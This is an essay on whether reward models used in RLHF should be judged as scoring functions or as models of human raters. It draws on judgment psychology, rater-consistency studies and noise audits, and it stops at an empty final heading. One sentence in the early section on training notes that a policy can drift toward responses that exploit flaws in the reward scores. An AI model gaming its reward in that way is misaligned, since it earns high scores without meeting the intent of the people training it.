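# Testing reward models as models of human judgment

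## Two things a reward model can be asked to do

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores to train the large language models that write the responses. Usually, human raters read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and engineers fit the reward model to many such choices until it gives higher scores to the sort of response that raters chose. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

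There are two standards for judging a reward model. The first is whether it scores better responses above worse ones. Judged only this way, the model is a scoring function, and how it arrives at the right order does not matter. The second is whether it accurately models how particular raters judge, including their mistakes. The two standards agree wherever raters reliably choose the better response, but they differ where raters err, because an accurate model of the raters would reproduce their errors.

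### How a reward model is made

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Engineers first take a language model that can only continue text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. Then they collect raters' choices and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

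The middle step relies on comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public collection of ratings. A participant asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up one data point.

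The network that learns from such data is usually a language model too. Engineers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. The input to this new layer is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model). In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

In the last step, the language model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty normally keeps the policy close to where it started, since otherwise it can drift toward responses that exploit flaws in the scores. A simpler use of the reward model leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes several responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF is no longer the only option.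 Some methods fit the policy to raters' choices without a separate reward model, and where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the result of the check. Lambert describes RLHF today as one component of a longer training process, and the dominant one where preferences matter.

### From choices to scores

Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for two responses and $r(x,A)$ for the score of $A$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ is then

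$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $A$ equal the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Similarly, in chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

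To fit the network, engineers minimise the average surprise at what raters did. With $n$ choices, where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big).$$

A choice to which the model gave probability 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the sum. A choice to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0.

Only differences between scores enter this formula, and that leaves something free. Take any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

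$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

Adding a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt to a reward model $r$ gives a model $r'$ that predicts the same choices and has the same loss. No number of comparisons can favour $r$ over $r'$, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 7 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore carries no information about which response people like better. Training the policy doesn't determine the constant either, because $c(x)$ changes the expected score on that prompt by the same amount whatever the policy writes, which leaves the best policy the same.

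*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought this method to deep learning, already contained both ways of judging a reward model. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on the choices of contractors, who compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They wrote that the reward estimate can be interpreted as a "preference-predictor" if it is viewed as a hidden factor behind the person's judgments. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is. That changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$, where $d$ is the difference between the clips' total rewards, so it can never exceed 0.95. These assumptions describe the raters, but the main test of success was how well the robots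 moved and the programs played, compared with training on the true reward. Passing that test did not require the assumptions to be true of the contractors.

### An item on which the standards conflict

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question. One is short and correct, and the other is longer and reads well but contains a factual error. Sixty raters choose the longer one.

A model of the raters should give the longer answer a 0.60 probability of being preferred, which means scoring it $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405$ higher than the correct answer. A scoring function should rank the correct answer first, which requires that difference to be negative, so no pair of scores can do both. Adding more raters who split the same way would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.60 more precise.

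The item is invented, but it draws on earlier research. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites findings that models trained to mimic human judgments favour longer responses, and that people take assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

On this item, the fitting loss favours describing people's choices over ranking the correct answer first. Averaged over the 100 choices, the loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.60. A model that gave the longer answer 0.40, and so ranked the correct answer first, would have a loss of 0.754. Overconfidence would increase the loss more. A model that gave the longer answer 0.95 would have a loss of 1.23, well above the 0.693 it would get by outputting 0.50. A check that counted only whether the model gives the majority's choice the higher probability would pass both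 0.95 and 0.60.

Unlike the constant, the scale of the scores matters here. Doubling every score preserves each ranking but changes the 0.60 to 0.69, so the model works just as well as a scoring function but is now wrong as a model of the raters. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed spread before training on them, which is sensible if the aim is a good policy, but the rescaled numbers no longer give back the fitted probabilities. Selection departs even further from the raters' judgments, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring answer would return the longer, mistaken one every time, while the raters would choose it six times in ten.

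*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) makes the most direct case for the scoring function. It argues that a reward model, like an evaluation metric, takes in a text and returns a measure of its quality. Earlier researchers had trained text generators on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text. Nobody mistook those metrics for theories of how readers judge, and the generators produced garbled text that scored well. Much of the RLHF literature is less clear about which job a reward model is meant to do. Liu and colleagues define the reward as an unobserved measure of a response's quality and a few lines later estimate it from raters' preferences, although the two quantities differ on the 60% item.

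### Four claims inside the descriptive reading

Someone who calls a reward model a model of the raters could mean several things by it:

1. It predicts choices. For a given pair of responses, its output matches the share of raters who choose each one.
2. It weighs features as the raters do. Length, correctness or a confident tone count for as much in its scores as in their judgments.
3. It reacts to changes as the raters do. If an editor lengthens an answer and leaves everything else alone, the score moves as far as the raters' choices move.
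4. It holds for a named population, whether that is one person, the average of a group or the whole spread of opinion within it.

Each claim needs its own test, because a reward model can satisfy one and fail another. The correct Ramaphosa answer was also longer than the other answer. If every pair were like this, a reward model that responded only to length would predict choices as well as one that responded only to correctness, but at most one of them could be weighing features as the raters do. Weights estimated from ordinary responses also don't establish what effect an edit would have. Raters may favour answers with neat headings because careful answers tend to have them. Adding headings to a careless answer could then raise the reward model's score without making raters like the answer more.

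These gaps exist because data are finite. A model that correctly predicted choices for every possible pair, including edited pairs, would also have to react correctly to changes. But real datasets cover only a small, unrepresentative part of what a policy might write.

The 60% could come from very different populations. Sixty of a hundred raters might always choose the longer answer while the other forty never do, or all hundred might be undecided and each choose it six times in ten. An output of 0.60 is correct for the average in both cases, but it is correct for each individual rater only in the second. Describing the spread of opinion takes more than one number.

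### Models of judges before reward models

Psychologists were fitting equations to people's judgments long before language models existed. They started from the lens model of Egon Brunswik, who mainly studied perception. In this model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly, such as the size of a distant object, from cues that are each only partly reliable. Brunswik compared the cues to rays that scatter from the object, and the person to a lens that brings them back together. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) describes three quantities that can each be measured with a correlation. *Ecological validity* is how closely a cue tracks the object, *utilisation* is how heavily the person relies on the cue, and *achievement* is how closely the final judgment tracks the object. *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) reports a study in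 which someone stopped a student as she went about her day and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Over 93 such situations, her estimates correlated about 0.99 with the measured sizes, on a logarithmic scale.

In these terms, a scoring function is judged by achievement, while a model of the raters describes their utilisation. At 0.99 the difference hardly matters. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the lens model to a harder task, where the difference mattered a great deal. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe the work in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's judgments and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47. Hammond also fitted a linear equation to each clinician's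 judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85. The equations described the clinicians well, but some of the clinicians were relying on invalid cues.

Hammond had IQ scores to check against, but his companion study of patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia had no outcome measure, so he could only compare one judge's equation with another's. This became the usual form of the research, called *policy capturing*. The "policy" is the judge's set of weights, not a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. A judge rates many cases, the analyst records the value of every cue in each case, and a regression of the ratings on the cues gives the weights. Chen and colleagues have now applied this method to 29,347 AI responses that 1,396 PRISM participants rated. Features that the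 participants' preference survey didn't mention, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures designed to match the qualities the survey asked about.

Fitting a reward model can be a form of policy capturing, despite the model's size. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of the network's internal features, fitting it to choices amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. The features serve as cues, but there are thousands of them, and nobody chose or named them. In practice, training also adjusts the features, which makes the weights even harder to interpret.

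In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) called a model of judgment *paramorphic* if it gives the right outputs but is not meant to describe the process that produced them. He borrowed the term from mineralogy, where calcite is called a paramorph of aragonite because the two have the same chemical formula but different crystals. Hoffman pointed out that when $X + Y$ is positive, it equals $\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$, so if one formula predicts a judge's ratings, the other predicts them equally well, and the ratings cannot show which calculation the judge performs.

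Even the weights can be misleading. In another of Hoffman's examples, one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments and a second correlates zero with them, but the cues correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression gives the second cue a weight of −0.57, even if the judge never saw it. Hoffman proposed a different index of importance that gives this cue a weight of zero. The judges' own accounts could be misleading too. One psychologist explained at length how he combined test scores in patterns, but an equation built from his description correlated 0.88 with his judgments, slightly less than the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

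Hoffman was content with this, because he used "description" to mean prediction and did not require a model to resemble anything inside the judge. We can make the same modest claim for a reward model, and probably should, since nobody thinks a rater's mind contains a transformer. But this paramorphic claim covers only the kinds of case the model was fitted on. Two equations that give the same scores to every natural response can give different scores to an edited one, and a policy in training soon writes responses unlike those the raters saw.

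The best-known result of the tradition concerns the value of such models as replacements for people. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by the questionnaire profiles of 861 people. He fitted a linear equation to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared clinician and equation on accuracy. In 86% of cases the equation did better than the clinician it came from. The lens-model equation explains how that can happen:

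$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the clinician's accuracy, $R_e$ is how well a linear formula can predict the diagnosis, and $R_s$ is how well a linear formula can predict the clinician. $G$ is the agreement between the two formulas, and $C$ is the agreement between the clinician and the diagnosis that the formulas don't capture. The formula that replaces the clinician is perfectly consistent, so its $R_s$ is 1, the second term vanishes, and its accuracy is $G R_e$. In Goldberg's data $G$ averaged 0.68 and $R_e$ averaged 0.46, which gives 0.31. The clinicians themselves averaged 0.28, because their lapses from their own rules lowered their accuracy slightly more than their subtler insights raised it.

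So a model of fallible judges can beat them at their own task, but a reward model may not gain as much over its raters. Goldberg's gain came from removing inconsistency, and averaging the 29 clinicians did that at least as well. Their composite scored 0.35, and an equation fitted to the composite scored 0.33. A reward model fitted to many raters at once already has most of that benefit. Goldberg also quoted a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that misconceptions common to the judges carry over into the model. If the raters in the 60% example chose the longer answer because they share a bias toward length, removing their inconsistency will not put the correct answer first.

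Tests of the descriptive claims have to follow a certain order, because each depends on the one before. The analyst starts with the ratings, because if length and accuracy always rise together in the rated pairs, there is no way to tell which of them raters weigh. Repeated ratings then let the analyst separate noise from systematic bias, and the amount of noise limits how well any model could predict the ratings. Next, the analyst tests whether the model predicts unseen judgments. Parameter recovery follows, in which the analyst simulates raters with known preferences and checks whether fitting returns those preferences. The analyst then compares the model's biases with the raters'. Current reward-model benchmarks are easier to interpret alongside these results. The last question is whether to train a policy on a faithful model of the raters, since that requires having such a model.

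## Collecting ratings that can test the model

Public preference datasets often hold one choice per pair of responses and no record of who made it. These data are enough to fit a reward model but not to test whether the model describes the raters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that collecting one judgment per pair assumes that different raters, wordings and contexts would all reveal the same preferences.

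For the invented 60% item, a dataset with one label per pair would contain just one of the hundred choices, so nobody could tell whether raters split 60–40 or 95–5. Even all hundred choices wouldn't show whether the raters disagree with each other or are each undecided, but asking the same people again would. If their views are firm, everyone repeats their first choice. If each rater picks the longer answer six times in ten, the chance of making the same choice twice is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so nearly half would switch.

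With one label per pair, an analyst can still run a coarser check by gathering all the pairs to which the model gives a probability near 0.60 and seeing whether raters chose the favoured response about 60% of the time. But a model could pass this check even if its probabilities were too high for half of those pairs and too low for the other half.

### What a better dataset contains

| Element | What it lets an analyst find out |
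|---|---|
| Several raters per item | The preference probability for that item |
| Rater identifiers | Whether disagreement follows particular people or groups |
| The same item, shown to the same rater after a delay | How often raters contradict themselves |
| Both presentation orders | Whether position on the screen shifts choices |
| Reworded but equivalent items | Whether wording shifts judgments when the meaning stays the same |
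| A "no preference" option | Which choices raters made only because they had to answer |
| Strength of preference | Whether a rater sees a large difference or a slight one |
| Response times | A possible sign of strength that raters don't have to report |

MultiPref, a public dataset, has several of these. Two crowdworkers and two people screened for expertise judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Where annotators disagreed, a single anonymous label would have depended on who judged the pair.

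Sometimes several raters judge each pair, but the released data leaves out the details. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer2, another public dataset, but the version Jha examined had only aggregated scores and no rater identities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a follow-up dataset that averages the three most similar judgments of each pair. After pairs on which judgments were still far apart were also removed, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, reached 0.843. This cleaning removes most of the disagreement, so the data can't be used to test whether a reward model predicts disagreement, though the cleaning makes sense if disagreement is just error.

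Presentation order can strongly affect which option people prefer. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Researchers collecting ratings therefore need to vary the order and record it.

Repeats can also reverse the order, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. On 24 repeated judgments of overall similarity, they gave the same score 16 times, and the average change was a third of a point. Combining the delay with the reversal saves effort, but the analyst can't tell which one caused a rater's answer to change. Repeating some items in the original order would separate the two effects.

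### PRISM

PRISM, the source of the Ramaphosa example, has much of what the usual dataset lacks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and first asked them to show on sliders how important it was that a language model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Of these people, 1,396 then held conversations with models, some about anything they liked and others about their values or something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two responses at each turn.

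Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good. This makes the ratings suitable for testing a model of the raters, because ratings from people who follow a company's rubric partly reflect the rubric. Each of the 68,371 scores has a rater identifier, so an analyst can compare what people said they wanted with what they rated highly. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of the participants back two years later for another experiment.

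PRISM also has gaps. Participants wrote their own prompts, so, as Jha notes, no two raters scored the same item. Some prompts were nearly identical (seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, or something close), but the responses they saw differed. The public data do not record where each response appeared on the screen, and they give the time only for a whole conversation (about nine minutes on average), not for each rating. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to stay within 50 words, to keep length from confounding the ratings. This limit makes other influences easier to see but leaves little evidence about how raters react to very long answers.

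### When raters contradict themselves

Raters can contradict themselves for several reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to divide raters' answers into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it. The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.
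- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording or occasion can produce a different answer.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads a response or misunderstands the scale.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's real values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

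To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives matching answers to the same item at different times, in different wordings and in both presentation orders. On a 100-point scale, they count two ratings as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. They also propose checking whether the rater's positions on related items fit together. None of these checks would catch a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "supportive", because that rater could still be consistent.

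They then found 44 cases in PRISM where one rater had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

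These counts are weak evidence about how common non-attitudes are. The researchers looked only at contradictions, so the counts do not show how often raters were consistent. They classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. PRISM raters also saw responses side by side. A plain greeting might deserve a high score next to a garbled one and a lower score next to a warmer one, even if the rater's taste had not changed. And because both responses in later turns came from one model, two identical replies could have appeared on the same screen. The selection rule did not exclude such cases, which would not be retests.

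The rest of the evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. The dataset deliberately includes many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in the dataset that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a very similar request in different words.

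The averages suggest that wording explains only some of this. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the change of wording shifted ratings in one direction. But two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those individual differences almost cancelled out, as they would if raters were just inconsistent. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how much the scores would have varied without a change of wording.

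### What filtering the raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted results are that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both depend on how they measured inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated

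$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from } a}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can range from nearly harmless to very dangerous, so a rater who carefully separates them, giving 10 to a mild request about child safety and 90 to a terrible one, can also have a ratio near 1. A rater who gives everything on the theme a 95 will have a ratio close to zero, provided their other ratings vary. The ratio therefore doesn't measure whether raters repeat their judgments.

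This also offers another explanation for why inconsistent raters were more lenient (a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating correlated at −0.65). A rater who marks everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful will have both a low ratio and a high mean. Filtering by the ratio could then remove the raters who better distinguish degrees of harm and keep the indiscriminately strict ones.

The headline numbers need adjusting as well. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To set each label, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only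 from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The published figure of 18.7% appears to be the sum of the two, or 28 labels. The researchers did not try dropping a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many borderline labels flip by chance.

### A weak preference or none

Suppose we do have proper repeats and raters do contradict themselves. It still doesn't follow that they have no preference. In a *random utility model*, a rater's liking for a response has a stable part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the rater chooses whichever response has the higher total at the time. (With a particular distribution for the varying part, this gives the Bradley-Terry model.) If the rater chooses $A$ with probability $p$ and the two occasions are independent, the chance of making the same choice twice is

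$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A rater who prefers $A$ three times in four has $q = 0.625$, so they contradict themselves more than a third of the time despite a clear leaning. A rater with no leaning has $q = 0.5$. A single contradiction is quite likely from either rater, so it does little to distinguish them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that someone who chooses $A$ in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that random utility models do not distinguish such people from those who have no preference, or from those whose answers vary systematically with things like wording and order.

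Raters who choose at random make a preference look weaker, but they don't reverse it. If 60% of raters choose $A$ nine times in ten and the rest choose at random, the overall share for $A$ is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, which is the right prediction for that population. Systematic variation is more serious, because raters without a view who tend to pick the response on the right can produce a false majority. An analyst can add a term for position to the model, but only if the dataset records the position of each response. Ghafouri and colleagues say a reward model should not learn such effects. That is right for a scoring function, but a model of the raters should include these effects because they are part of how those people judge in that setting.

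People may notice little about their own choices. Wu had 50 participants choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps. Some even praised the response they had rejected. This is good evidence that written explanations can't replace repeated choices, but weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants never got to compare the two responses side by side and choose again.

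### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like it when an assistant draws on remembered facts about them. Participants compared two responses to each question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

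| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every pair had the same $p$, the overall rate would imply $p = 0.80$, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The same calculation for slight preferences gives 0.71, which fits a weak leaning better than no leaning. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because a rater who switched to "about the same" counted as disagreeing. But the rate for slight preferences rests on only 29 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 74%, even before allowing for the comparisons coming from at most ten people. Chance could also explain the gap between strong and slight preferences.

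Because of the low agreement, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This tests more cleanly whether a model picks the right side, but it leaves out the pairs on which a model of the raters ought to give probabilities near 0.50. The test therefore can't show whether the model is overconfident about those pairs.

Measuring consistency need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats can identify a rater who answers at random, but the standard error of that rater's agreement rate is still about 10 percentage points. Distinguishing a weak preference from no preference would take many more repeats, or an analysis that combines raters.

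### Response time as a sign of strength

When raters seldom see the same pair twice, the speed of a choice may help show how strong the preference is. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. The smaller the difference between two options, the longer this takes and the more often the rater picks the less preferred one. A fast answer is therefore some evidence of a strong preference, even if the rater sees the pair only once.

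Raw times are hard to compare, because some people read faster and some responses are longer. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by using only the order of times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. Suppose a rater made one choice quickly and another slowly. Let $s_1$ be the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the quick comparison, and $s_2$ the difference in the slow one. Training then maximises

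$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

This is the probability of ranking the quick choice first, the slow one second and a fixed zero last. The zero contributes the 1 in each denominator. Ranking it last pushes both differences above zero where possible, so the model also learns which response won. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

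If the model gives the quick choice a difference of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, $P$ is 0.42. If it swaps them, $P$ falls to 0.17. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the two observed choices a probability of 0.53 in both cases, so the choices alone are no reason to prefer either version.

In simulations, where Kaufmann and colleagues generated the response times themselves, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61–83% of the data. It did poorly with the real response times in MultiPref. One likely reason is that those times included the time raters spent reporting the strength of their preference, judging several categories and writing justifications. Using raters' own reports of strength raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Ranking comparisons by how much the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0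 points.

So far, the case for paying several people to judge the same pair is stronger than the case for timing one of them. A fairer test of response times would measure from when both responses appear to when the person chooses, before any other question. It would also need to check the resulting probabilities against repeated choices, because score differences fitted partly to response times no longer simply estimate the log-odds of choosing one response over another.

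## Separating rater noise from systematic bias

Once several people have rated the same responses, some of them more than once, an analyst can start to ask where the errors in the ratings come from. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, so it pushes judgments in one direction. Noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to radiotherapy, where doctors have to outline a tumour before they treat it. They give the book's equation for the total error:

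$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

The book also splits noise into parts. One doctor may draw larger outlines than her colleagues on every scan, which is *level noise*. Another may draw larger outlines only for certain kinds of tumour, which is *stable pattern noise*. And a doctor may outline the same tumour differently when tired, which is *occasion noise*. If the parts are independent, their squares add up:

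$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{stable pattern}^2 + \text{occasion}^2.$$

To measure noise, the book recommends a *noise audit*. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and measures how much their answers differ. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the real figure was about 55%. Measuring this difference didn't require knowing the correct premium. Bias is harder to measure because an average error can only be calculated against a correct value.

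### An example on a 100-point scale

Suppose raters score AI responses from 0 to 100, and suppose we have a standard that fixes what each response deserves. Let $y_{ijt}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives to response $i$ on occasion $t$. A *mixed model*, which combines fixed values for the responses with random differences between raters, is

$$y_{ijt} = \mu_i + b_i + L_j + P_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

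Here $\mu_i$ is the score the response deserves and $b_i$ is the bias all raters share. $L_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is in general, $P_{ij}$ is that rater's lasting reaction to this particular response, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ varies from one occasion to the next. The last three average zero. Suppose their standard deviations are 8, 10 and 12, and the bias is 5 points for long answers and zero for short ones. The noise variance of a single score is then $64 + 100 + 144 = 308$. If $n$ raters each score a long answer once, the mean squared error of their average is $308/n + 25$.

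| Scores averaged | From noise | From bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, once | 308.0 | 25 | 333.0 |
| 1 rater, five times | 192.8 | 25 | 217.8 |
| 5 raters, once each | 61.6 | 25 | 86.6 |
| 50 raters, once each | 6.2 | 25 | 31.2 |

Adding raters does not remove the 25 that comes from systematic bias, and with thirteen or more raters it is the larger part of the error. Asking one person five times helps much less than asking five people, because it averages out only the occasion noise.

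An analyst who doesn't know the three standard deviations can work them out if many raters score the same responses and score some of them twice. Subtracting each response's average score leaves only the differences between raters, and these remainders have a variance of 308. When the same rater scores two different responses, the two remainders share only $L_j$, so their covariance across raters is 64. When the same rater scores one response twice, the remainders also share $P_{ij}$, and the covariance is 164. The variances are therefore 64 for level noise, 164 − 64 = 100 for stable pattern noise and 308 − 164 = 144 for occasion noise. Without retests, the analyst can't calculate the covariance of 164 and knows only that the variances of stable pattern and occasion noise add up to 244.

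Most audits stop at that point. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had several people label the same test questions, some in a laboratory and some online. One task was to decide whether a statement such as "He drinks milk" is plausible. Noise in the labels changed estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%, and estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases. But nobody labelled the same question twice, so the audit could not isolate occasion noise.

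Kejriwal and colleagues measure level noise as the standard deviation of the raters' average labels, but those averages also contain some noise of the other kinds. In the 100-point example, with ten responses per rater, this method would give 9.4 instead of 8. Their revised measure of pattern noise is the standard deviation, across questions, of how much raters disagree on each question. It equals zero when everyone agrees, as they intended, but also when raters split evenly on every question. The mixed model avoids both problems.

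We know little about how large each part of the noise is in ratings of AI responses. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of medical studies, found stable pattern noise more often than occasion noise. That is some reason to think the invented 12 for occasion noise is too high relative to the 10 for stable pattern noise. But a count of studies is weak evidence about size, because a study can detect occasion noise only if someone judges the same case twice.

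### What comparisons cancel

Reward models usually learn from choices between two responses, and this removes level noise. If rater $j$ compares $A$ with $B$, the difference between their private scores is

$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (P_{Aj} - P_{Bj}) + (\varepsilon_{Aj} - \varepsilon_{Bj}).$$

The rater's generosity $L_j$ cancels, for the same reason that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged. The variance of the difference is $2 \times (100 + 144) = 488$. If different people had scored the two responses, it would be 616.

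The other kinds of noise remain, as does the bias whenever one response is longer. Suppose a long and a short answer deserve the same score, the noise is normally distributed, and each rater picks the response they privately score higher. The difference between a rater's two scores then favors the long answer by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1, so about 59% of raters choose the long answer.

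### What flips and a shared bias do to the scores

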